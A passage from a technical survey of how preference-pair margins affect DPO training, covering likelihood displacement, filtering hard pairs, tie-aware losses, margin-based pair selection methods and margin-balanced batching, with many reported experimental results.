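| Probability of "Yes" | 5% | 29.4% | 76.0% |
| Log-probability margin | 2.14 | 3.14 | 4.14 |

The loss falls at both steps because the margin rises. But the model ends up answering "Yes" three times out of four, although "Yes" does not appear in the training pair.

Razin and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They trained on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agrees with a statement. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability shifted to variants such as "yes".

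For longer responses, the model's internal vectors at each position also matter. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. The paper's centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

A high score predicts that lowering the probability of the rejected response will also lower that of the chosen one. When models were trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from different points in the ranking, chosen responses lost more log-probability in sets with higher scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict this displacement, so a search for near-identical wording will miss many of the pairs that cause it.

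Displacement sharply lowered refusal rates in safety training. For each unsafe prompt, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from a model that already refused most such prompts, and ranked refusals above non-refusals. In more than 70% of pairs, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B, even though no pair ranked a non-refusal above a refusal. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a term that directly rewards making the chosen response more likely also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

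The same filter did not help with general chat data. When Pang and colleagues tried it on UltraFeedback with Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rate fell from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 8.1% when they kept 90% of the pairs and 6.2% when they kept half. This fits Razin and colleagues' suggestion that displacement is often harmless in instruction-following.

### Dropping pairs the model cannot learn

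Gao and colleagues argue that even correctly labelled pairs can do harm if they are too difficult for the model. They first measured difficulty by the "learned step", the point in training after which a held-out pair's implicit margin stays above 0.4. Pairs reached this point in a similar order across four models and ten training subsets for each.

Tracking every pair after every update takes too much computation, so they used validation loss instead. They split the dataset in half, trained a DPO model on each half, and used each model to compute the loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged each pair's three losses. These averages correlated with the learned step at 0.92 to 0.93.

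Selective DPO trains only on the pairs with the lowest validation loss, in order from easiest to hardest. With the easier half of UltraFeedback, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama 3 8B. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the gain came from leaving out the hard ones.

A high validation loss means a low held-out implicit margin, so the harder half includes the negative-margin pairs as well as many near-zero ones. Wrong labels could therefore explain some of the gain. Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset, and performance still fell when training reached them. That test is weak because flipping a whole group also makes its correct labels wrong. Flipping only the labels that a reward model disputed is a better test, and it raised the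 length-controlled win rate by less than one point.

The best share of data to keep grew with model size. On the 7,000-pair Argilla mixture, performance peaked after training on the easiest 64% of pairs for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, 71% for the 7-billion version and 81% for the 14-billion version. These peaks are from curves fitted to ten runs per model, with a reward model judging performance. The 7-billion model also benefited from the 3-billion model's ranking of the pairs, but less than from its own.

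Dropping hard pairs can weaken a model's skills as well as remove noise from the data. Mistral's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, was 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Part of the drop was due to formatting, because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test did not accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

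### Imitating the chosen response instead

Pang and colleagues split UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 random pairs from each. The wider the gap, the better the trained model did on AlpacaEval 2. Training on narrow-gap pairs also produced smaller implicit margins, and the loss fell more slowly. This shows that a model trained with DPO learns less from narrow-gap pairs than from wide-gap ones, though the narrow-gap pairs may still be useful.

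Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from the widest gap to the narrowest and uses DPO on those with a gap of at least 0.5. It then switches to supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate a given answer, for the 7,387 pairs below that threshold. For a chosen response of T tokens, the second loss is

L_SFT = −(1/T) Σ log π_θ(y_w,t | x, y_w,<t).

The rejected response does not appear in this loss, so the loss does not push down the probabilities of both responses together. The stage also depends less on the label. At least 4,000 UltraFeedback pairs have identical ratings, and if both responses in such a pair are good, it hardly matters which one the model imitates.

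The table shows the results with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Arena-Hard compares a model's answers to difficult questions with an older GPT-4's answers, and a tie counts as half a win here. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 31.2% | 5.94 |
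| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 6.8% | 14.0% | 32.5% | 6.09 |
| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 32.1% | 5.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 26.3% | 6.17 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 15.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral 7B, SimPO | 4.3% | 5.5% | 19.5% | 5.34 |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 3.9% | 5.5% | 16.6% | 4.98 |
| Mistral 7B, MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 20.5% | 5.55 |

MixDPO scored highest in every comparison except Arena-Hard with Llama 3, where it did worse than ordinary DPO. Pang and colleagues also tried stopping training before the narrow-gap pairs, to isolate the effect of imitation. Continuing with supervised fine-tuning on those pairs gave a clearly higher length-controlled win rate than stopping, but made little difference to the raw win rate.

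The benefit depends heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 cut Llama 3's length-controlled win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%. At a threshold of 1.5, which sends half of the dataset to supervised fine-tuning, the win rate was 3.8%, almost the same as before preference training. Supervised fine-tuning on every chosen response gave 0.3%. Pang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's chosen responses are not good enough to imitate on that scale.

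The rating gap also worked better than other ways of picking the difficult pairs. With explicit margins from a Skywork reward model, the length-controlled win rate was 7.1%. But that run used a learning rate ten times lower than the main run's, so the difference may not come from the margins.

### Giving ties their own label

Many developers discard ties. The Llama 3 team, for example, dropped pairs with similar responses before DPO. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites this example and proposes keeping such pairs, labelling them as ties, and replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with one that allows three outcomes.

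The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that a judge cannot perceive differences below a threshold α. For an implicit margin m,

P(chosen wins) = σ(m − α) and P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) σ(m − α) σ(−m − α).

On clear pairs, this is DPO with a target margin of α. The Davidson model, from 1970, instead keeps the Bradley–Terry odds between winning and losing, and makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two:

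P(chosen wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m) + 2ν e^(−m/2)) and P(tie) = 2ν e^(−m/2) × P(chosen wins).

Chen and colleagues set α to log 3 (about 1.10) and ν to 1, so that equally good responses tie half the time. With ν = 1, the Davidson model is equivalent to running two independent Bradley–Terry comparisons, each at half the margin, and counting a split result as a tie.

| Margin | Rao–Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
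| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 2 | 71%, 25%, 4% | 53%, 39%, 7% |
| 4 | 95%, 5%, 1% | 78%, 21%, 1% |

Training on a pair as a tie moves its margin towards zero, whether the margin is positive or negative. At a margin of 2, the Rao–Kupper loss lowers the margin with a gradient factor of 0.67 and the Davidson loss with 0.23, whereas DPO would treat the pair as a win and raise the margin with a factor of 0.12. At a margin of zero, both tie losses have zero gradient, but DPO raises the margin with a factor of 0.5.

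To test this on translation, the researchers sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, they used the TL;DR dataset and treated the pair with the smallest implicit margin for each prompt as a tie. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the models worse. With either tie model, the policy performed about as well as with DPO on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference model.

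The researchers then measured implicit margins on 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs from another translation set. These are the means and standard deviations at β = 0.1:

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

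The mean margin on tied pairs is close to zero in every row, but the spread differs by a factor of ten. After DPO on clear pairs alone, the margins on most ties implied a near-certain preference, sometimes for one translation and sometimes for the other. The tie models removed most of this false confidence. They also shrank the margins on clear pairs, but the mean of those margins is 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations above zero in all four rows, so the smaller margins do not imply worse rankings.

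Chen and colleagues defined these ties with an automatic measure, and they note that no large dataset with human-labelled ties existed at the time. The NeurIPS version (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also reports gains over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. According to Chen's conference slides, the ties in translation were trade-offs, pairs that different quality measures ranked in opposite orders. The ties in mathematics were pairs of correct solutions to a problem that the model had solved in all eight attempts. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds ties to the Bradley–Terry model in a similar way and reports consistent gains over DPO.

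Ties can help make a model more robust without a new loss. The blog post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* recommends adding them as ordinary preference pairs. If two equally good answers differ in length and are labeled at random, the longer one wins half the time, so the model learns to give length less weight. In the post's experiments, making 10% of the data ties substantially reduced reliance on such irrelevant features and improved performance on unfamiliar data. The main experiment was small, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model choosing between two hotels. Chen and colleagues found that ties harmed DPO, but they tested on data similar to their training data, so the two findings are compatible.

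### Choosing a treatment

The arguments for dropping near-zero pairs and for keeping them conflict less than they seem to. Gao and colleagues removed the half of UltraFeedback with the lowest held-out implicit margins, while Pang and colleagues changed the loss for the 12% with the narrowest rating gaps. Both found that DPO learns poorly from the pairs they call difficult. Pang and colleagues add that training the model to imitate the chosen response can make some use of a small number of these pairs.

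They disagree about how far the two measures overlap. Gao and colleagues found that rating gaps and explicit margins had similar distributions for easy and difficult pairs. Pang and colleagues report a clear positive correlation between rating gap and validation loss. Read literally, this means that pairs with wide gaps are harder, so they presumably mean that wide gaps go with low losses. The advantage of Selective DPO is also less certain than its first results suggested. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, Llama 3's raw win rate was nearly twice as high with Selective DPO as with DPO, but its length-controlled win rate was slightly lower. Longer answers may therefore explain much of the gain, and Gao and colleagues list a tendency towards long answers as a limitation.

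Near-duplicates are the best pairs to drop, especially in safety training, where training on a pair of refusals can teach a model to comply. It also makes sense to drop pairs that are too hard for a small model, as long as the remaining data still covers skills such as mathematics. The discarded pairs are worth trying again with a larger model.

DPO with an arbitrary label helps little on true ties. When Pang and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs with equal ratings, the length-controlled win rate fell slightly for Llama 3 and rose slightly for Mistral, whether the responses were good or bad. A tie model makes better use of such pairs when staying close to the reference model matters. Imitation is an option only when both responses are good, because otherwise it would teach the model to copy a bad answer.

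Trade-offs are the worst pairs to drop, because they show how people weigh one quality against another. Each pair needs several labels. A tie label is accurate if people split evenly, but if 70% prefer one response, the best margin is 0.85, and a tie label would pull it towards zero.

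## Choosing and building pairs by margin

A developer can also rank a whole dataset by margin and train on one part of it, instead of treating doubtful pairs group by group. Researchers disagree about which part to use. Deng and colleagues recommend the pairs with the largest margins. Huang and colleagues choose pairs with a large explicit margin and a small margin in the policy's own log-probabilities. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) recommends prompts whose responses are all good and score about the same, so their margins are small.

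### The case for large margins

As well as showing that noisy labels shrink a model's parameters, Deng and colleagues argue that selecting large margins inflates them again.

If each label depends on the true margin plus a random error, the margin estimated from the labels can be smaller than the true one. Suppose the true margin is 2 and the error is +2 or −2 with equal probability. The chosen response then wins 98% of the time with the positive error and 50% with the negative one, or 74% on average. The margin that best fits 74% is 1.05, about half the true one. This happens because the sigmoid curve flattens out, so a positive error raises the preference rate by less than an equal negative error lowers it.

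The argument for inflation is that training on pairs with a large sum of true margin and error produces larger parameters. An error rarely reverses the label of such a pair, and the errors in these pairs tend to be positive. Both effects make the labels more consistent.

The tendency towards positive errors is a selection bias, and it has a cost. Suppose that true margins have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, that the scorer adds an independent error to each, and that a developer keeps the top 10% by score. With normal distributions, the selected pairs have these averages:

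| Standard deviation of the scorer's error | Mean margin according to the scorer | Mean true margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 1.8 |

Selection still gives a larger mean true margin than random choice, which would give 1. But a worse scorer gives the selected pairs larger estimated margins and smaller true ones.

The inflation may not cancel the shrinkage. If noise only halved every margin, a developer could correct for it in DPO by halving β, without selecting pairs. A better reason to select pairs is to remove wrong labels. This reason applies most clearly when the scorer did not produce the labels, because a large positive margin then means that the scorer agrees with the label. When the same reward model labels and selects the pairs, selection favors the pairs whose margins it overestimates most.

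The experiments fit this explanation. Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO on different sets of 2,000 pairs and had GPT-4 judge the results.

| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Near zero, by reward model | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative, by reward model | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Near zero, by small DPO model | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
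| Most negative, by small DPO model | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Whole dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

The pairs with the most negative margins did far more damage than those with margins near zero. Yet the training loss fell as fast on the most negative pairs as on the pairs with the largest positive margins, while on the near-zero pairs it levelled off at a higher value. A model can learn bad preferences as easily as good ones, so a fast-falling loss is not evidence of good data.

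### Combining two scorers

No single scorer worked on every dataset, so Deng and colleagues combine a reward model's margins with those of the small DPO model, in a method called BeeS. It clips each margin m to a range from L to U and converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

p = (m − L) / (U − L).

With two scorers, the combined value is

P = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)].

The method then keeps the pairs with the highest P. These are some invented pairs, with L = −2 and U = 6 for both scorers:

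| Reward model's margin | DPO model's margin | p₁ | p₂ | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −2 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |

The formula is meant to rank a pair low if either scorer gives it a low margin. A margin at the lower limit acts as a veto. The effect is weaker just above the limit, and a pair with margins of 5 and −1 ties with one that both scorers put at 2. Deng and colleagues therefore add that the cut-off must exclude negative margins. The formula also assumes that the scorers' errors are independent, so it would count the same evidence twice if both scorers were DPO models from one family.

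The main test used 6,000 pairs, about 10% of each dataset, to train two versions of Llama 3 8B. "Base" is the pretrained model after supervised fine-tuning, and "Instruct" is Meta's chat model. In the second dataset, Llama-UltraFeedback, each pair consists of the best and worst of five responses from the Instruct model, as ranked by a reward model called PairRM. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

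| Training pairs | UltraFeedback, Base | UltraFeedback, Instruct | Llama-UltraFeedback, Base | Llama-UltraFeedback, Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random 10% | 12.3% | 22.7% | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| Largest explicit margins | 16.6% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 35.1% |
| Largest implicit margins | 19.3% | 29.7% | 18.9% | 33.7% |
| BeeS | 19.5% | 30.0% | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Whole dataset | 17.3% | 28.6% | 19.9% | 32.3% |

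Selecting pairs by implicit margin worked better on UltraFeedback, while explicit margins worked better on the other dataset. BeeS beat the better of the two by only 0.2 to 1.3 points, so its main benefit is that developers do not need to know in advance which kind of margin to use. With other models, training on the 10% subsets BeeS selected beat training on the whole dataset by 0.2 points for Qwen 2.5 14B to 8.0 points for Mistral 7B.

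The method also helped when the model generated new pairs in each of three rounds. Keeping 5,000 of the 20,000 pairs per round raised the Instruct model's final length-controlled win rate from 44.5% to 48.5%.

Training on large-margin pairs can harm the model when β is small. Once training has widened a pair's log-probability margin by 100, the pair's weight σ(−m) is 0.00005 at β = 0.1 but 0.27 at β = 0.01, so at the smaller β training keeps pushing the responses apart. With β = 0.01, training on 3,000 BeeS pairs from Llama-UltraFeedback worked about as well as training on the whole dataset. But when Deng and colleagues used the same β with 6,000 large-margin pairs from UltraFeedback, the models sometimes wrote repetitive or garbled text, and win rates fell by more than 10 points. For Mistral, the log-probability of the chosen responses dropped from −400 to −1,400 and that of the rejected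 ones from −600 to −4,600. A lower learning rate or a single pass through the data avoided the problem.

### Pairs the model has still to learn

A large explicit margin may be wasted on a model that already has the preference. Huang and colleagues start from the fact that, at the optimum of the penalised reward problem, the policy's implicit margin equals the explicit one. The difference between the two therefore shows how much the model still has to learn. Their metric, alignment potential, is

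|explicit margin| − |policy's current margin|.

DPO's implicit margins are all zero before training, so the second term uses SimPO's reward. That reward's factor β sets the balance between the terms. The ranking depends only on the explicit margin as β approaches zero, and only on the policy's margin when β is very large.

The absolute values are meant to handle wrong labels. In the mislabelled pair described earlier, the reward model's margin was 6.2 and the policy's was −5.5. Simple subtraction gives 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, which would make the pair one of the highest priorities. With absolute values, the result is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

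A policy margin of +5.5 would also give 0.7, so the metric scores a pair the policy confidently misorders the same as one it has almost learned. If the label is right and the policy is wrong, the metric discards a pair the policy should be trained on. Huang and colleagues judge the risk worth taking. In their comparison, GPT-4 agreed with the labels notably more often for the top 10% of pairs selected with absolute values than for the top 10% selected without them.

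Their proof concerns a different quantity, |explicit margin − implicit margin|. It shows that always training on the pair with the largest such gap needs fewer than half as many updates as random sampling, assuming the explicit rewards are correct. The gap is 11.7 for the mislabelled pair.

Huang and colleagues tested the practical metric by training with SimPO on the 40% of pairs that ranked highest, about 24,000. The length-controlled win rate was 2.5 points higher for Llama 3 8B and 6.2 points higher for Gemma 2 9B than when training on a random 40%. Ranking by either margin alone also beat random selection, but by less.

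They then had each model rewrite 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, built new pairs from its answers, and added the best 10,000 to the original pairs. With Llama and SimPO, selecting the new pairs by alignment potential gave a length-controlled win rate of 43.8%, compared with 41.1% for selecting by explicit margin. With Gemma and SimPO, the two methods were almost equal, at 66.9% and 66.8%.

### Good responses with similar scores

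Lee and colleagues object that a margin doesn't measure how good the responses are, since scores of 9 and 8 give the same margin as scores of 2 and 1. They plot each prompt by the mean and variance of the scores of all its responses. With only two responses, ranking prompts by variance is the same as ranking them by the absolute size of the margin.

They put the third of UltraFeedback with the highest variance in one group and split the rest into halves with high and low mean scores. The scores measured similarity to an answer from GPT-4o. These are the AlpacaEval win rates for Llama 3 8B:

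| Training data | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random third | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| High variance | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Low variance, low mean | 11.6% | 5.2% |
| Low variance, high mean | 17.7% | 25.2% |
| Whole dataset | 18.2% | 17.5% |

Neither low variance nor a high mean was enough by itself. With SimPO, the third with the lowest variance reached a win rate of 6.3%, and the third with the highest mean reached 4.8%. The pattern held with either scorer, and the low-variance, high-mean group had a win rate of 27.6% with scores from a reward model and 16.3% with scores from GPT-4. In a repeat with three random seeds, the low-variance, high-mean group averaged 16.8% and the high-variance group 8.8%.

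The advantage did not hold for every model and dataset. For Mistral 7B with DPO, all three groups scored between 6.7% and 7.2%, and the low-variance, low-mean group scored highest. On Preference-Dissection, a dataset with human labels and two responses per prompt, Llama's win rates with DPO were between 4.3% and 5.0% whichever group it trained on.

### Building pairs from many samples

A developer who generates the responses can set the margin directly. The usual method samples about five responses from the policy, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the best with the worst. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that performance eventually falls as the number of samples grows, even though more samples should give better chosen responses and wider margins. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 45.2% with 5 samples to 46.9% with 20,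 then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

To find out why, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards for each prompt. They took the responses closest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ, plus the highest and lowest, and trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings. They did this for four starting models with 200 samples per prompt, and repeated some of the pairings for Llama 3 8B Instruct with 400:

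| Rejected response | Chosen: highest reward | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Lowest reward | 42.0% | 39.4% |

Very small margins and the largest margins both worked badly. Margin size mattered much less between those extremes. Moving the rejected response from the mean reward μ to μ − 2σ raised scores by 1 to 4 points, while moving it from there to the lowest reward lowered them by 7 to 11 points.

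Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to overfitting. Pairs of the highest- and lowest-reward responses had the lowest training loss, and they argue that such wide reward gaps saturate the loss and weaken the learning signal. But the DPO loss does not contain the explicit margin, so the saturation must come from how easily the policy separates the two responses. The worst of 400 responses may also be broken, in which case the model learns little about ordinary mistakes from the pair. Another possible cause is β, which was 0.01 for this model. Deng and colleagues saw large-margin pairs garble a model's output at the same setting.

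Their practical recipe takes the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen response and the lowest of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but if rewards follow a normal distribution, it averages μ − 1.2σ. The table suggests that this difference does little harm to performance. Performance generally improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, although Llama 3 8B Instruct declined slightly after 100. At 400 samples, its win rate was 49.1%, about four points above its five-sample result.

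#### Wider margins against coverage

Best-of-N sampling also widens the margins that a reward model learns, roughly in proportion to N. But *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* shows that as N grows, the chosen response is nearly always one of the very best, so the data contains few comparisons among middling responses. This lowers connectivity, which is how well the pairs cover the test data.

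The best N therefore depends on the number of pairs. In a simulation with known rewards, large values of N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 trained as accurate a reward model as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, using a quarter as many labels but twice as many generated responses. A large N makes sense when labels are expensive, and a small N when generation is expensive. However, small values of N never overtook large ones on these real prompts. The experiments also measured only the accuracy of reward models, not the quality of policies trained with them.

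The margin also depends on which responses the developer samples from. With N = 5, a response at the 90th percentile beats one at the median by a margin of 2.35. If the developer adds mediocre responses between the two, so that the weaker one drops to the 30th percentile, the margin rises to 4 × log(0.9/0.3) = 4.39. The paper recommends placing extra responses between the kinds that the reward model most needs to distinguish. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where those kinds are harmful and acceptable answers, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy and adding high-scoring ones reduced it.

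#### Margin relative to distance

Two responses can differ in ways that have nothing to do with quality, such as tone or the use of emoji, and DPO learns from those differences too. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, therefore divide the margin by a measure of how different the responses are:

DCRM = [σ(r) − 0.5] / (e + p + 1).

Here r is the explicit margin, e is the number of token edits that turn one response into the other, and p is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair with r = 2, e = 100 and p = 19 scores 0.0032. A pair with the same margin but e = 400 and p = 79 scores 0.0008.

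Across their training sets, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the gain in length-controlled win rate, compared with 0.43 for the margin alone. They then picked the pair with the highest DCRM for each prompt from existing pools of responses. For Llama 3.2 1B trained on its own responses, this raised the win rate from 22.8% with the largest-margin pairs to 24.8%. For Llama 2 7B, both methods gave 22.4%. Distance can refine a selection by margin but cannot replace it, since dropping the margin from the formula cut Llama 2 7B's win rate to 14.8%.

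DCRM favours pairs in which the rejected response is about as likely as the chosen one. In Cai and colleagues' programming experiments, unlikely rejected responses worked better, perhaps because programs can vary less in tone.

### A sweep in which the margin hardly mattered

Tsai and colleagues published their study of Direct Nash Optimization in 2026, but its runs date from the second half of 2024. In each of three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote several answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o rated them from 0 to 6 alongside an answer of its own. A chosen response needed a rating of at least 5, and the rejected one had to fall below it by a minimum gap. The researchers varied that gap:

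| Minimum gap | Pairs | Mean rating of rejected responses | Mean answer length after training, in characters | Length-controlled win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 2,978 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 2,931 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 2,619 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 2,551 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 2,542 | 38.1% |

The number of pairs fell by a factor of 82 while the win rate stayed within 2.4 points. The untrained model scored 31.7%, so training on even the smallest set produced most of the improvement.

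The gap was not the only thing that changed, so this result does not show that margins are irrelevant. At 32 pairs per update, one pass over 1,815 pairs takes 57 updates and one over 148,764 takes about 4,650, although the researchers capped each round at 2,000 updates. Fewer updates could have cancelled the benefit of cleaner pairs. The share of pairs in which GPT-4o wrote the chosen response also varied, from about 30% at the two smallest gaps to 35–38% at the others. GPT-4o also judged the final comparison and wrote the answers the model competed against.

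Every run in the sweep required a minimum gap, and every chosen response already had a high rating, so even the loosest setting excluded many doubtful pairs. The sweep also used separate training scripts, and its run with a gap of 2 scored 6.2 points below another run in the study with the same gap. Differences of two or three points between single runs are therefore hard to interpret.

### Why the advice conflicts

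Some of the conflict arises because the papers measure different things. Deng and colleagues favour large implicit margins from a small model already trained on some of the dataset's labels, so a large positive margin means that the label fits the pattern in the other pairs. Huang and colleagues favour small margins from the policy before preference training, when a large margin means only that the policy already assigns one response a much higher probability. Lee and colleagues use the variance across all responses to a prompt, so one terrible answer puts an UltraFeedback prompt in the high-variance group even if the stored pair contains two good ones.

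The best choice of margin also depends on dataset size. With only a few thousand pairs, wide margins help by giving the model clear labels. The best-of-N simulation suggests that at a hundred thousand pairs, coverage becomes the limiting factor and wide margins can hurt. Advice from 2,000-pair experiments may therefore not apply to a full dataset.

Selecting pairs by margin can also favor longer or shorter answers. In the Direct Nash Optimization sweep, larger gaps led to shorter answers. BeeS may have had the opposite effect. In three of the four main comparisons with training on the whole dataset, it raised the raw win rate by 3.6 to 3.9 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 1.4 to 2.2, which suggests that longer answers produced some of the gain.

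Step count is the most serious confound in any claim that a small subset beats the whole dataset. Deng and colleagues made two passes over each training set, so training on everything took at least ten times as many updates as training on a subset. On TL;DR, training on 2,000 random pairs gave a win rate of 46.5%, compared with 36.8% for all 92,858. Random pairs are no cleaner than the rest, so the shorter training must have helped.

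Comparisons between subsets of equal size avoid this problem. In the 10% experiments, BeeS beat random selection by 4.9 to 10.1 points of length-controlled win rate, a stronger result than its lead over training on the whole dataset. Anyone trying a selection rule on new data can run the same check by training a second model on a random subset of the same size.

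## Spreading margins across training batches

A developer can also keep the pairs and change how they are grouped into batches. Reward Margin Optimization (RMO), which Ru and colleagues published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, fills each training batch with pairs whose margins differ widely. It also filters the data before training and adds a term to the loss.

### The filter

The filter compares the base model with a proxy, which is a copy trained on the whole dataset. The margins must be log-probability margins, because the base model's implicit margins would all be zero. The filter removes a pair if its margin is negative under the base model and even lower under the proxy. In DPO, a fall in the log-probability margin is equivalent to a negative implicit margin, so the removed pairs are ones that the proxy failed to learn despite training on them. The filter removes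 a pair whose margin falls from −5 to −20 but keeps one whose margin falls from +5 to −20, because the second pair's margin was positive under the base model.

The next step thins out the remaining pairs at random. Ru and colleagues write that it removes pairs with small margins, but the formula they print does the opposite. If x is the absolute value of the proxy's margin, the printed probability of keeping a pair is

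P(keep) = ½ [1 − tanh((x − τ)/γ)].

Under the printed formula, with the paper's settings of τ = 14 and γ = 1, a pair with x = 10 will almost certainly be kept and one with x = 18 discarded. Changing the minus sign before tanh to a plus gives the rule described in the text. The experiments probably used that rule, because the filter removed only 6% of pairs. Margins in this dataset have a standard deviation of nearly 150, so the printed formula would have discarded more than 90% of pairs. It is worth checking the sign in the released code before reimplementing the method.

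### Dealing out the pairs

RMO divides N pairs into n batches of m pairs each:

1. Compute log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x) for every pair.
2. Sort the pairs from the lowest margin to the highest.
3. Deal them out in strides, so that batch 1 gets pairs 1, n + 1, 2n + 1 and so on, and batch 2 gets pairs 2, n + 2, 2n + 2 and so on.
4. Pick one pair from each of two random batches and swap them if that raises the total of the within-batch variances. Repeat until the recent improvement falls below a threshold such as 0.1%.

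None of this changes the spread of the dataset. For batches of equal size, the law of total variance gives

variance of all margins = average variance within batches + variance of the batch means.

The left side is fixed, so raising the variance within batches is the same as making the batch means more equal. The table shows this for twelve invented margins with a mean of 1 and a variance of 22.

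| Method | Three batches | Batch means | Average variance within | Variance of means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorted | (−6, −4, −3, −2), (−1, 0, 1, 2), (3, 4, 6, 12) | −3.75, 0.5, 6.25 | 5.21 | 16.79 |
| Shuffled | (−2, 6, −1, 4), (12, −3, 2, 1), (0, −6, 3, −4) | 1.75, 3, −1.75 | 17.96 | 4.04 |
| Dealt in strides | (−6, −2, 1, 4), (−4, −1, 2, 6), (−3, 0, 3, 12) | −0.75, 0.75, 3 | 19.62 | 2.38 |
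| After one swap | (−6, −2, 1, 12), (−4, −1, 2, 6), (−3, 0, 3, 4) | 1.25, 0.75, 1 | 21.96 | 0.04 |

Dealing in strides gives each batch a slightly larger margin than the one before it in every round, so the batch means rise from first to last. Swapping the 4 in the first batch with the 12 in the last removes nearly all of the difference between those two batches' means.

### How little a shuffle leaves to gain

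Random batches already contain most of the spread. If V is the variance of the whole dataset, the mean of m randomly chosen margins has a variance of about V/m. That leaves V(1 − 1/m) within the batches, and no arrangement can put more than V there. The largest possible gain over a shuffle is therefore

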